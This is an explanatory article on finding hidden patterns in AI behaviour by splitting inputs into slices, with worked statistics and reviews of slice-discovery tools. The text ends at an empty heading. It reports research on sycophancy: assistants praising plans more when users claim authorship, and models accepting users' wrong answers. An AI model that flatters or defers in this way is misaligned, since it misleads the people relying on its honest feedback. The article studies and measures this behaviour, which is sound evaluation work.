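# Searching input features for hidden deviations in AI behavior, and the multiple-comparisons problem

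## How can an average hide a systematic deviation?

Stratified residual analysis is a method for checking goal attributions, which are claims about what an AI system is trying to do. People make such claims to predict behavior. For example, someone who thinks a chess program is trying to win expects it to capture an undefended queen. The residual is the observed behavior minus the predicted behavior. Residuals can average to zero over many cases and still follow a pattern. An analyst can find the pattern by sorting the cases by some property of the input, such as who the user is, and averaging the residuals in each group. But there are so many ways to sort the cases that some will show a pattern by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem.

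### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. In its simplest example, a mouse has a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally often, and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese but pursues it imperfectly gives its actual moves an average log probability of −0.50, while the hypothesis that it moves at random gives them −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

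Imagine a second mouse, not in their paper, that always goes for cheese on the left but goes for cheese on the right only 60% of the time. It also reaches the cheese in 80% of trials, and by the same formula it also scores 0.19, even though the two mice behave differently. The scores match because the best-fitting prediction is 80% on either side, and the score depends only on how often the mouse goes for the cheese overall.

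*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them, but argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, residual analysis loses little, because it needs a prediction specific enough to be wrong. Attributing a goal to a system can produce such a prediction whether or not there is a fact about what the system really wants.

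### A thousand flawed plans

Suppose an evaluator attributes the goal of giving honest feedback to an AI assistant that people ask for advice. Allowing for some lapses, the evaluator predicts that the assistant will criticize a flawed plan in 80% of cases, then collects 1,000 conversations, each with a flawed plan, and finds criticism in 800 of them. The residual for each conversation is its score (1 if the assistant criticized the plan, 0 if it did not) minus the predicted 0.8. This gives +0.2 for each of the 800 critical replies and −0.8 for each of the other 200. The residuals sum to 160 − 160 = 0, so their mean is zero and the attribution looks perfect.

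The records also show whether the user mentioned having written the plan. This is a feature, meaning any property of an input or its context by which one can sort cases. All cases that share a feature, or a combination of features, make up a slice. Stratified residual analysis computes the residuals separately in each slice:

| Slice | Conversations | Criticized | Rate | Mean residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
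| User wrote the plan | 200 | 100 | 50% | −30 points |
| All others | 800 | 700 | 87.5% | +7.5 points |
| Everything | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

A shortfall of 30 points on a fifth of the cases exactly cancels an excess of 7.5 points on the other four fifths. Whenever the prediction equals the overall rate, the deviations across slices, weighted by slice size, must cancel. So if the evaluator took the 80% prediction from the assistant's past average, a mean residual near zero is very weak evidence that the attribution is right.

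How much of the behavior does authorship account for? Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, gives one answer. For an outcome that is 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and it splits exactly into two parts:

- Between slices: 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.80)² + 0.8 × (0.875 − 0.80)² = 0.018 + 0.0045 = 0.0225
- Within slices: 0.2 × (0.50 × 0.50) + 0.8 × (0.875 × 0.125) = 0.05 + 0.0875 = 0.1375

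The variance between slices is the variation that goes with authorship, about 14% of the total. A forecaster who learns who wrote each plan can cut the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.1375. The remaining variance is within slices. For example, the assistant criticizes half of the users' own plans, and authorship doesn't help predict which half. The share between slices is only 14%, even though the rate of criticism falls from 87.5% to 50%, because single yes-or-no outcomes vary a great deal even when one knows the rate precisely. Shares of variance therefore tend to look modest even where the rates are far apart.

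Real assistants have behaved much like this one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They made each request once plainly and once with an added sentence in which the user claimed to have written the text, or to like or dislike it. The feedback was frequently more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The text was the same each time, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

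*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive praise with something very close to a residual. It takes the praise in a reply and subtracts the praise warranted by the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability. GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1% of replies overall but in 53.9% of replies on moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 12.0% of replies overall, 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. The score sets negative values to zero, so too little praise in one conversation cannot offset too much in another, but this means the score does not measure insufficient praise.

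Any error in the prediction also carries over into the residual. In this study, the warranted amount came from a formula that the researchers fitted to their own labels. Two schoolteachers who labeled replies without training in the method agreed with the researchers only moderately, with an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.454.

An average can also hide deviations that run in opposite directions, because they cancel out. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 models factual questions with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate with the correct opinion and least accurate with the incorrect one. When the user presented a wrong answer as a view they shared with the model, accuracy fell by 29 points, to 28%. An evaluator who pooled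 the correct and incorrect opinions could get an average close to the baseline and conclude that the models ignore what users think.

### Chance and size

A gap between two slices may be due to chance. The null hypothesis is the assumption that a feature makes no difference to the behavior. If authorship made no difference, the 200 conversations about users' own plans would be like a random sample of the 1,000, and they would typically contain about 160 criticisms, give or take 5. The evaluator found 100. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is far below one in a billion.

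The effect size measures how large a difference is. A p-value does not measure this, nor is it the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the evaluator had only ten conversations about users' own plans, and five contained criticism. The rate would still be 30 points below the prediction, but an assistant with a true rate of 80% would produce five criticisms or fewer in about 3 out of 100 such batches. Conversely, with half a million conversations in each slice and rates of 80.0% and 80.3%, the p-value would be about 2 in 10,000, even though hardly anyone would care about the difference.

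Slice Finder, the tool Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) present in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, therefore reports a slice as a problem only if it passes both tests. It compares each slice with all the other cases and divides the difference by the typical spread of the outcomes. On that scale 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large, and the invented assistant's reticence about users' own plans comes to 0.88.

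One example is a program that guesses from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its overall error was 0.35, on a measure where zero is perfect and random guessing scores 0.69. But the error was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates. Such comparisons assume that the evaluator picked the slice of the data in advance, which is hard to do when there are so many possible slices.

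### When one feature at a time is not enough

Consider a different assistant, for which the prediction and the overall rate are again both 80%. The evaluator records the tone of the user's message and the topic of the plan, and has 250 conversations for each combination:

| | Plan about money | Plan about health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal message | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Casual message | 70% | 90% | 80% |
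| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Splitting by tone or by topic alone gives residuals of zero. Splitting by both shows that the assistant is 10 points too high or too low in each of the four cells. An effect that appears only when two or more features are combined is called an interaction. The variance between tones is zero, as is the variance between topics, but the variance between the four cells is 0.01.

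Kearns, Neel and colleagues describe an extreme case in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). Their imaginary classifier accepts all black men, all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so a check of race alone or gender alone finds nothing wrong. Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine learning methods produced similar subgroup violations on real data.

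Even when an evaluator tests the right combination of features, the choice of comparison group can hide a deviation. *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), compares each group with the group that differs from it on every defining feature. Women under 25, for instance, are compared with everyone who is 25 or older and not female. This needs far fewer tests than comparing all pairs. Applied to the four cells above, though, it compares formal messages about money (90%) with casual messages about health (90%) and finds no difference, and the two 70% cells also match each other. Chung and colleagues instead compare each group with all the other cases, which gives 90% against 76.7%.

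### When splitting reverses a comparison

Suppose the developer of the first assistant releases a new version, and the evaluator logs another 1,000 conversations with flawed plans.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| User wrote the plan | 100 of 200 (50%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| All others | 700 of 800 (87.5%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Everything | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |

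The new version criticizes more often than the old one in both slices but less often overall. This is because most of its users happened to bring their own plans, and both versions criticize less often in those conversations. With the old mix of users, the new version's overall rate would have been 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%.

An average can hide a systematic deviation through Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. In Edward Simpson's 1951 figures, a medical treatment and its control both succeed in 50% of all patients, but the treatment does better among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%).

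A reversal can happen only if the splitting feature is related to the outcome and the groups being compared contain it in different proportions. No reversal can happen when the proportions are the same, as random assignment makes them in large samples. Each group's overall rate lies between its lowest and highest slice rates, so the two groups' ranges must also overlap for a reversal to occur, as 50–87.5% and 60–95% do here. The encyclopedia cites simulations that put the chance of a reversal at 3% or less, but describes their practical value as doubtful where researchers can group real data along many dimensions.

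The paradox matters for residuals because the gap between two slices might disappear once a further feature is taken into account. Perhaps users who write their own plans tend to write short ones, and the assistant seldom criticizes anything short. The gap of 37.5 points could then shrink to nothing among plans of equal length, which would mean it was due to length rather than authorship. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the user's remark while keeping the text the same, and Seo and colleagues did so by asking the same question under each condition. A log of ordinary conversations has no such controls.

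### Three kinds of deviation

A deviation may be the same everywhere. If the assistant criticized 70% of flawed plans regardless of who wrote them, the residual would be −10 points in each slice and in the overall mean, and the evaluator could probably keep the attribution and lower the predicted rate.

A deviation may instead be confined to a subset of inputs, like the assistant's leniency toward users' own plans. The overall mean can then miss it, and no single correction to the prediction will fit both that subset and the remaining inputs. The evaluator has to ask whether "gives honest feedback" still describes the system.

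Finally, a deviation may be unrelated to any recorded feature. For example, the assistant may criticize one plan and let another pass, even though the two plans don't differ in any recorded feature.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square, and took the shortest route as the prediction. The model made more errors when the grid was larger or had denser walls, while rotating or mirroring the grid made no statistically significant difference. Then they added a key that opened nothing. The model still made the optimal move 97.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% in a version where it needed the key for a door, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the useless key.

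A stray move will often go toward the key by accident, so that figure is only suggestive. Their test with two equally short routes, one with a key on it, is better evidence. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an indifferent agent would have done so in about half.

A deviation that is unrelated to any recorded feature isn't necessarily random, and repeating the same input can show whether it is. Seo and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, and five runs over 268 questions gave identical outputs. With this setting, any difference between two answers comes from the inputs, including properties that nobody recorded. Arghal and colleagues let the agent's choices vary and ran it ten times on each grid, so part of their unexplained variation is due to chance differences between runs.

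For the invented assistant, the 0.1375 within slices could come from chance or from a feature missing from the records. To tell which, the evaluator could send each plan ten times. If the assistant criticizes the same plan in only some runs, part of the leftover is chance. If it always criticizes one plan and never criticizes another in the same slice, some feature missing from the records separates them.

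## How many ways are there to split the inputs, and how is a list of features searched?

The evaluator with 1,000 conversations had a reason to look at authorship, and later at tone and topic. Someone who starts from a log without such a reason has to try many features, alone and in combination. The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of features that even a fast computer needs a search strategy.

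### Counting the slices

Suppose every feature is a yes/no question, such as whether the user wrote the plan or whether the message contains a number. A slice is then a short list of conditions, each of which fixes the answer to one question. There are C(d, j) ways to choose j questions out of d, and 2ʲ ways to answer them. The number of slices with at most k conditions is therefore the sum of C(d, j) × 2ʲ for j from 1 to k. With 100 features it grows like this:

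| Conditions | Slices with exactly this many | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 2 = 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,950 × 4 = 19,800 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 161,700 × 8 = 1,293,600 | 1,313,600 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 × 16 = 62,739,600 | 64,053,200 |

If a slice can have any number of conditions, each yes/no feature can be required to be yes, required to be no, or left out, so d features give 3ᵈ − 1 slices. That is 59,048 for ten features and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for a hundred. Features with more than two values give even more slices. Two features with ten values each give a hundred slices with two conditions, compared with four for two yes/no features.

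People who run such analyses usually limit the search. The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits keep the search manageable, but it will miss any deviation that appears only when more attributes are combined than the maximum allows.

### How the data run out

If ten independent yes/no features each split a log of 10,000 conversations in half, splitting by all ten at once gives 1,024 cells with about ten conversations each. When the assistant's true rate of criticism is 80%, the rate measured on ten conversations will typically be off by about 13 points, so a 10-point deviation like the ones in the tone-and-topic example would be too small to distinguish from noise. With twenty such features there are over a million cells, and at least 99% of them are empty.

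Slices with few conditions contain many more conversations. One condition leaves 5,000 conversations, two leave 2,500 and three leave 1,250, enough to measure a rate to within about one percentage point. These counts assume that each condition splits the conversations evenly. If each condition holds in only 10% of conversations, one leaves 1,000, two leave 100 and three leave ten. Even a large log may therefore contain almost no conversations with, say, doctors who write in French about drug trials.

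The slices also overlap heavily. Each conversation has one answer to each of the 100 questions, so it belongs to 100 slices with one condition, 4,950 with two and 161,700 with three. A few odd conversations can therefore shift the averages of many slices.

### Size, simplicity and strength

The search for unusual subsets of a dataset became a field in the 1990s under the name subgroup discovery. *Efficient discovery of interesting statements in databases* (Klösgen, 1995) described Explora, an early system that searched databases for statistical patterns. Klösgen wrote about it again in a book chapter, *Explora* (1996). He was already worried about both the "immense combinatorial possibilities" and the large number of findings a user would have to read.

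Atzmueller's *Subgroup Discovery* (2015) reviews the work that followed. In one of his applications, which is close to a stratified residual analysis, physicians at a German hospital used the method to check whether any of them documented a particular diagnosis more or less often than average.

A search needs a rule for ranking slices, and the difficulty is that small slices can deviate wildly while large ones cannot. A slice that holds 90% of the cases will always have a rate close to the overall rate. Many of the scores that Atzmueller lists have the form

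nᵃ × (rate in the slice − overall rate),

where n is the number of cases in the slice and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much size counts. Here are three invented slices from a log of 1,000 conversations in which the assistant fails to criticize the plan 20% of the time:

| Slice | Conversations | Uncritical replies | Excess over 20% | Score, a = 0 | Score, a = 0.5 | Score, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
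| A | 10 | 10 | 80 points | **0.80** | 2.5 | 8 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 30 points | 0.30 | **4.2** | 60 |
| C | 600 | 192 | 12 points | 0.12 | 2.9 | **72** |

The choice of a determines which slices rank highest. With a = 0, only the strength of the deviation matters, so tiny slices rank highest unless the user sets a minimum size. With a = 1, the score is the number of uncritical replies beyond what the overall rate predicts, which favors slices that affect many users. With a = 0.5, the score tracks how surprising the slice would be if the feature made no difference, because chance deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√n. No value is best in general, since a low a suits a search for rare but extreme behavior and a high a suits a search for what most affects users.

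Simple slices are also more useful, because a developer can act on "the user wrote the plan" but usually not on a list of six conditions. One way to keep slices simple is to drop any slice that deviates no more than some simpler slice that contains it.

### Searching without checking everything

Atzmueller divides the algorithms into heuristic ones, which are faster but may miss the best slice, and exhaustive ones, which always find it.

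The usual heuristic is beam search. It scores all the slices with one condition, keeps the best few (say 20), adds every possible further condition to each, keeps the best 20 of the results, and repeats. With 100 yes/no features, each round after the first scores at most 20 × 198 = 3,960 slices, whereas an exhaustive search would score 19,800 slices with two conditions and 1.3 million with three. But beam search can miss a deviation that appears only when conditions are combined. In the tone-and-topic example, each of the four slices with one condition (formal, casual, money, health) has a mean residual of zero. If 20 other slices score higher, the beam drops all four and never reaches the combinations that contain the deviation.

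Exhaustive methods save time by skipping groups of slices that provably cannot beat the best score found so far. With a = 1, a slice with n conversations and m uncritical replies scores m − 0.2n, so slice C scores 192 − 120 = 72. Adding conditions to a slice can only remove conversations. At best, this removes every critical reply and keeps every uncritical one, giving a score of m − 0.2m = 0.8m. So once the search has found slice C, it can skip all narrower versions of any slice with fewer than 90 uncritical replies, because they must score below 0.8 × 90 = 72. Atzmueller calls such a bound an optimistic estimate.

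The answer is the same as if the computer had scored every slice, so it is still the best of 1.3 million candidates, however few the computer scored. The trick fails for a = 0, because any slice with one uncritical reply might contain a narrower slice with only that reply, which would have a rate of 100%.

### Slice Finder step by step

Slice Finder, a 2018 tool by Chung and colleagues, applied this kind of search to the errors of machine learning models. It is now an old method, and *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists it alongside many successors, including SliceLine, which uses linear algebra to search far more slices. Slice Finder is still a good method to follow in detail because each step is simple.

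The method first cuts numeric features such as age into ranges. If a feature has too many values, it keeps the most frequent ones and groups the rest as "other values". It then forms every slice defined by one condition and compares each slice with all the cases outside it.

The comparison has two parts. A slice goes forward only if its effect size reaches a threshold that the user chooses. The slices that remain then face Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two average errors by its standard error, the amount by which the difference would typically vary from one sample to the next:

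t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(variance₁/n₁ + variance₂/n₂)

For the assistant that criticized 50% of users' own plans and 87.5% of the others, the difference is 0.375. The variances are 0.25 across 200 conversations and 0.109 across 800, so the standard error is 0.037 and t is about 10. Values above 2 or 3 would be rare if authorship made no difference. Welch's test suits a comparison of a small slice with everything else because, unlike the older Student's test, it does not assume that both groups have equal variance.

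Slice Finder tests the candidate slices in order, with the fewest conditions first, then the largest slices, then the strongest effects. A correction for repeated testing called alpha-investing determines how strict each test is. The tool adds slices that pass to its list of findings. It expands those that fail either part of the test by adding one further condition in every possible way, then repeats the procedure on the results until it has as many findings as the user asked for or no slices are left. The search is breadth-first, covering all the slices with one condition before any with two. Chung and colleagues call the structure it searches a lattice, since a slice with two conditions lies beneath both of the one-condition slices that contain it.

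Because Slice Finder expands slices that fail its tests, it can find an interaction that no single feature reveals. For example, the assistant criticized 70% of the casual messages about money, compared with an average of 83.3% in the other three cells. This gives an effect size of 0.32 and a t of about 4. Slice Finder would report this cell if the user set the effect-size threshold at 0.3, but not at 0.4.

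The tool never expands a slice it has already reported. Once "the user wrote the plan" is on the list, it does not look at "the user wrote the plan and the plan is about health". Chung and colleagues reason that the narrower slice holds a subset of the same cases and is harder to read. Klösgen's earlier system, Explora, followed the same rule, and he noted that the rule had drawbacks and did not by itself prevent large sets of findings. The rule reduces computation only slightly. With 100 yes/no features, reporting one single-condition slice removes 198 of the 19,800 two-condition slices (1%) and 19,404 of the 1,293,600 three-condition slices (1.5%).

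The rule can also leave the evaluator with the wrong description. Suppose the 200 plans that users wrote themselves include 100 about health and 100 about money, and the assistant criticizes 20 of the health plans and 80 of the money plans. The rate for users' own plans is still 50%, so Slice Finder reports authorship and does not split the slice further. The evaluator would conclude that the assistant flatters authors in general, when it does so only about health, since the 80% rate for money plans matches the prediction. Anyone who uses such a tool should split each reported slice again by hand.

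### What it found in the census data

The income-prediction program's average error rose with education, from 0.44 for bachelor's degrees to 0.49 for master's degrees and 0.56 for doctorates. But the effect size for doctorates is only 0.33, so a search with a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several comparisons, would not return that slice, even though its average error is the highest of the three.

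The top five findings from the lattice search were these:

| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married, living with spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of exactly 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of exactly 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

Nearly all of the husbands and wives must be among the married people, so the first three findings are nearly the same. The rule against expansion did not remove this overlap because "husband" is a separate condition, not "married" with another condition added. Atzmueller describes one remedy from subgroup discovery, weighted covering, in which the search gives less weight to cases it has already covered before it looks for the next slice, so that it favors slices with new cases.

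### Decision trees and clusters

Chung and colleagues tried two other ways of forming slices. One was a decision tree, which splits the data on the single condition that best separates the model's errors from its correct predictions, then does the same within each part. This is fast if the user wants only a few slices, and the conditions near the top of the tree are readable.

The tree's weakness is that its slices cannot overlap. Once it has split on marriage, every later slice contains only married or only unmarried people, so a problem that affects both groups is divided among separate slices. On the census data, the tree's first slice was also the married people. Its second was defined by four conditions (not married, a capital gain of 7,298 or more, a capital gain below 8,614, and education below a certain level) and contained seven people. For these comparisons, Chung and colleagues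 assumed that every slice was statistically significant, which is a generous assumption for a slice of seven people. On data about credit card fraud, the tree found no more than seven slices before its branches became too small to split.

A tree can also miss interactions for the same reason beam search does. In the tone and topic example, neither split alone separates critical from uncritical replies at all, so starting with either does not improve a tree that chooses one split at a time.

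Clustering groups similar cases without looking at the errors. In their tests, the average effect size of the clusters was around zero, since similar cases need not be ones on which the model fails. A cluster also isn't defined by conditions, so someone has to read its members to work out what they share.

To compare the three methods, Chung and colleagues planted problems in the data by scrambling the labels in randomly chosen slices. The lattice search recovered these slices most accurately. This is reasonable evidence in its favor, but the planted slices were combinations of feature values, which is what lattice search looks for. The result is weaker evidence about other kinds of deviation.

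### The most deviating slice at every size

Any score of the form above fixes the trade-off between size and strength in advance, through the value of a. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, instead look for the subgroup that deviates most for any chosen minimum size. They measure deviation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log probability lost by predicting the cases in a slice with the overall rate instead of the slice's own rate. The divergence is 0.22 for the users' own plans (50% against 80% overall) and 0.02 for all the other plans (87.5%).

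Their simulation illustrates a problem with weighting a score by subgroup size. One subgroup, 8% of the population, deviates from the background. Another, 15% of the population, is drawn at random from the background. With 30 cases from the first subgroup, the score that multiplies size by divergence ranks the second one higher more than 20% of the time, because the larger weight also magnifies the second subgroup's noise.

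Their theory uses regions they call atoms, within which the features make no further difference to the outcome. The last example has three atoms: users' own plans about health (100 conversations, 20% criticized), users' own plans about money (100, 80%), and everyone else's plans (800, 87.5%). Without a minimum subgroup size, the most deviating subgroup is always a single atom. A subgroup that combines atoms with different rates has a rate in between, so one of its parts must deviate more than the whole.

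With a minimum size, Yang and colleagues prove that there is always a best subgroup made of whole atoms plus a part of at most one more. In the example:

| Minimum size | Most deviating subgroup | Rate of criticism | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All own plans about health | 20% | 0.83 |
| 150 | The same, plus 50 of the own plans about money | 40% | 0.38 |
| 200 | All of the users' own plans | 50% | 0.22 |

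This is because the divergence is a convex function of the mixture. If a subgroup of fixed size contains parts of two atoms, one can swap cases of one for cases of the other, and the divergence will be greatest when the swap has gone as far as it can in one direction, leaving one of the atoms either entirely in the subgroup or entirely out of it. So one only has to choose among a limited number of atoms instead of all possible sets of inputs, and the same atoms work for every minimum size.

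This guarantee is strong, but it assumes that the true probabilities are known and that the world really is made of such atoms. In practice, AtomSD has to estimate the atoms from data with a kind of decision tree. Choosing the best set of atoms is also NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so AtomSD adds and removes atoms one at a time as long as the divergence improves. Neither step has a guarantee on a finite log. If the tree never separates health from money because of the weakness described above, no selection of atoms can recover the difference.

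AtomSD still does well on real data. Yang and colleagues ran it and four rivals on 19 datasets with five minimum subgroup sizes, searching one part of the data and measuring the divergence on the rest. AtomSD came first in 78 of the 95 combinations. Part of this margin comes from rivals that returned no subgroup of the required size and so scored zero, which happened more often as the minimum rose. But even at the smallest minimum, 50 cases, AtomSD was best on 14 of the 19 datasets. Its answer can be harder to read, because it may be several rules joined by "or" instead of a single list of conditions.

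### Where two groups of cases differ

An evaluator often wants to compare two sets of conversations, such as those with the old and the new version of an assistant. If both versions have answered the same inputs, Slice Finder can do this by treating the difference between their errors as the error to search. An ordinary subgroup search on the pooled conversations can miss a difference between the versions. If the old version is too harsh on some topic and the new one too lenient, the topic's average may match the prediction exactly.

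Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, search directly for subgroups in which two populations differ. Their method, DiffSub, looks for a list of conditions that maximizes

(share covered)ᵞ × (difference between the populations) − λ × (dependence on features).

The share covered is the geometric mean of the fractions of each population that fall in the subgroup, so it is zero if the subgroup is absent from either one. The difference is a divergence between the two populations' outcome distributions within the subgroup. The last term is a penalty that measures how much the outcome still varies with the recorded features within the subgroup. γ sets the weight given to the subgroup's size, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

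The penalty addresses the worry that authorship might only be a stand-in for length. Suppose DiffSub compares two populations, conversations in which the user wrote the plan and all the others, and returns the subgroup "plans under a page". If the rate of criticism within that subgroup does not depend on length or any other recorded feature, then a difference in the rate between the two populations there cannot be due to a difference in length.

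Xu and Vreeken prove that if the recorded features include every common cause of group membership and outcome, and the penalty term is exactly zero, the difference inside the subgroup is the one that changing group membership would produce. If someone assigned membership at random, the difference can be read as causal for any given subgroup, whatever the penalty. One study used a design close to this, adding the user's remark to an unchanged text.

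These conditions are hard to meet, because a log rarely records every common cause and DiffSub has to estimate the penalty with another model. On a benchmark with known treatment effects, the penalty reduced the error in the estimated effects from 3.77 to 1.73. A less readable method that doesn't produce subgroups had a lower error of 1.19.

DiffSub replaces sharp conditions such as "age over 45" with gradual ones, improves them step by step and then sharpens them again. This procedure can settle on a good subgroup without finding the best one. It also returns only one subgroup at a time. Xu and Vreeken describe the results as hypotheses that need outside confirmation.

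One example compares two programs that guess incomes from census data, one a simple linear method and the other built from many small decision trees. Among people without a PhD who had capital gains between 2,609 and 95,725, the linear program was wrong 20% of the time and the tree-based program 3%. About two thirds of these people had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the population, so a developer can see fairly clearly where the linear program fails.

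### The list has to exist

All of these methods begin with a table that gives each case a value for each feature. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that early slice finding depended on someone having specified the right categories and on the data containing them. The census data had 15 features that anyone can understand. In the credit card data, most features had names such as V14, and the top slice from the lattice search was a range of V14 values that covered 98 transactions. Even if that slice is real, it doesn't suggest why the program fails on it. A log of conversations is mostly text and has no columns for tone, topic or authorship until someone creates them.

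## How are features found when nobody has listed them?

A short program can record the length of each message in a conversation log, the hour it arrived and whether it contains a question mark. It is much harder to record whether the user sounds anxious or hints at having written the plan. There is also no fixed list of such features to check, because texts can differ in as many ways as people can describe.

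Features missing from the records can matter a great deal. Some programs that look for collapsed lungs on X-rays have learned to look for chest drains, which doctors typically use to treat the condition. These programs often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, where a miss could be fatal. Hospital records may not mention whether a drain is visible, so splitting the errors by age, sex or scanner could miss the pattern. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Domino* to explain why the slices that matter in images and other unstructured data are often hidden. People can look through the errors, but this is slow, and they tend to see what they expect.

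When nobody has listed the features, researchers mainly find them by grouping similar inputs, taking features from inside a neural network, or having a language model read examples and propose what sets them apart.

### Grouping similar inputs

Domino relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for inputs. Inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. Domino uses networks that place inputs and phrases in the same space, so the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the phrase "a photo of a dog".

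The method then divides the inputs into slices. It assumes that each slice has a typical embedding, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions, and it adjusts these to fit the data as well as possible. A weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embeddings. If γ were zero, the result would be ordinary clusters like those Chung and colleagues tried. If γ were very large, the inputs in a slice would share a type of error but have little else in common.

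Finally, Domino names each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of car photographs taken at night, this should remove "car" and leave something like "night". Domino then picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of thousands of phrases.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 cases where they already knew which slice of the data a model did badly on. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare kinds of example, some broke a correlation that the model relied on, and some had unusually many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first choice of name matched the correct name or a synonym of it for 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on the kind of slice.

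Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices, even though someone had already named each one. Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

The slices the method can find depend on the embedding. On photographs, general-purpose embeddings gave slices nearly 15 points more precise than the tested model's own activations did (the numbers it computes internally). The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a misleading correlation, probably because such a model has to represent the thing it relies on. With text, an embedding that mainly captures topic would scatter the users' own plans among clusters about health, money and travel, and no cluster would correspond to who wrote the plan.

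Unlike most free text, the tasks in that study had right answers. *BehaviorBox* applies the idea to language models by comparing the probabilities that two models give to each word of an existing text. On 80 million words, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, had nearly the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The method still found particular kinds of formatting and grammar that one of the two predicted better.

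Each word is represented by a 768-number embedding of the word in its context and the two probabilities, 770 numbers in all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents each input with a few features from a large learned set, then describes each word using about 50 of 3,000 features. Two numbers out of 770 would have had almost no influence on the result, so the researchers scaled up the probabilities until they made up 70% of the total magnitude. Domino's γ controls the same trade-off between the embedding and the probabilities.

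For each feature, the researchers took the 50 words that activated it most. They kept the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words typically differed by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, then named each group of words and checked the names in a second round. The researchers rewrote inaccurate names by hand and discarded groups whose words had nothing in common. The remaining features showed that the larger models were better at archaic spelling and vernacular, and that models trained for chat were better at some kinds of dialogue.

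The evidence for these findings is mostly examples that look convincing. The filter guarantees a gap on the 50 words, so the gap is evidence about the models in general only if it reappears in other text. The method can also miss differences in what the models would write, because it measures how well each model predicts text it didn't write.

A person can supply some of the information an embedding lacks. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start from a known error and ask a person whether other errors are of the same kind. For example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is farther north than London. A program might next pick out GPT-5's answer that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, and a person would confirm that this is the same kind of mistake. Each of the person's judgments helps train a classifier to recognize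 errors in that group, called a slice, and the classifier chooses the next case to ask about. Choosing the cases it was least sure of worked best.

They tried this on a collection of online comments. A few hundred labels were enough to recognize comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. Comments that readers had marked "sad" or "disagree" were harder to recognize, and one common type of classifier barely improved as the first 1,000 labels were added. A small neural network did better on "disagree", reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. These accuracies are hard to interpret without the size of the slice, because if a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered no would be right 80% of the time.

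The slices in this experiment also came from labels that people had already given the comments. The experiment is good evidence that a few answers can teach a program to recognize a known pattern, but someone still has to notice the first example of a new one.

### Features inside the model

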